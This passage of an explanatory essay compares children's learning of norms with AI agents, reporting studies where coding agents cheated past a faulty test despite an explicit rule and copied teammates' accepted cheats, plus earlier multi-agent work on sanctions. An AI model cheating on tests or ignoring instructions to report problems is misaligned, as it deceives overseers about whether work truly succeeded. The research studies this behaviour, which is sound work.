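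Here a model learns from the fine how seriously to take a rule that is already in its instructions, so it doesn't have to work out what the offender did wrong. In the café, an X appears on a character who has just moved, and the offence could be the timing, the direction or who was nearby. Choosing between rules that fit the same violations is harder, though seven- and eight-year-olds can solve a simple version of this problem.

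### When agents see others cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents that could see each other's work. The agents worked on programming tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. They were instructed not to cheat to get past the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't do the task as written.

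Seven percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated despite an explicit rule against it, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The children who watched Bandura's film also copied less after seeing a punishment.

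The agents may have understood the norm, though. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so they could learn a way to pass even from a rejected cheat, just as a child who sees her brother told off for taking a biscuit also learns where the biscuits are. To test whether agents learn prohibitions from sanctions, researchers would need a task in which the forbidden act gives them no advantage.

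Another possible reason is that language models tend to repeat text that is already in their input. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six very small models. When the input included a failed command and its error message, the models became more likely to write that command again. With four commands to choose from, the average probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6 to 54 percent. Most of the effect came from having the command in the input, regardless of the message's content, and an instruction not to repeat it didn't help.

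If larger models have a weaker version of this tendency, showing them a violation would encourage them to copy it even while the sanction discouraged them. Gumaan found that describing the failure without quoting the command removed about three quarters of the effect. Vaid could test the same remedy by replacing a rejected cheat with a short description of what was wrong with it. Similarly, a parent who says "no hitting" explains the rule without demonstrating the violation.

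Not all models tend to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An honest teammate's warning also reduced cheating among the other models, but much less when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After the warning, 82 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20 percent who copied an unlabeled one.

The agents didn't always keep the norms they picked up. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The model itself doesn't change during these experiments, so it keeps a norm only as long as the conversation or some record of it remains. A child who learns to dax can correct Max from memory the next day.

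### Earlier agents that learned from punishment

Before these experiments, researchers studied sanctions with simpler agents that learn by trial and error, gradually repeating the actions that bring rewards. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) introduced "silly rules", which have no direct bearing on anyone's welfare, and argued with a formal model that groups with more of them can do better if following the rules is no burden. The arbitrary norms in the debates and the café come from this line of work.

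Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, simulated agents that gathered berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned better when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made the agents quicker and more reliable at both obeying and enforcing taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The extra taboo probably gave them more practice. Children who correct each other over games might likewise be practising for more important rules, but this simulation can't show whether they are.

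In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent see all the sanctions in the group, including those against others. Each agent had a component that learned from these sanctions to predict what the group would disapprove of, and a built-in motive to punish the same behaviour. If the agents happened to favour one way of cooperating early on, this learning and punishment reinforced it until it became the group's norm, and fewer agents benefited from others' efforts without contributing.

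These agents learned from what happened to others, but their designers had built in much of what Sripada and Stich think children are born with. In the café, simple agents that learned by trial and error without those built-in parts succeeded in at most 13 percent of the tests, even after a million steps of practice under each norm. The built-in parts may therefore be useful, but the games were too different for a direct comparison, and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the simple agents in the café without a separate component for norms.

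Vinitsky and colleagues also let their agents punish others, which the newcomers in the debates and the café could not do. A newcomer in the café can only move or wait, and one in the debates has no answers that the others need. So neither experiment can show whether a language model that has learned a group's rule would object, as a three-year-old does, when the next newcomer breaks it.
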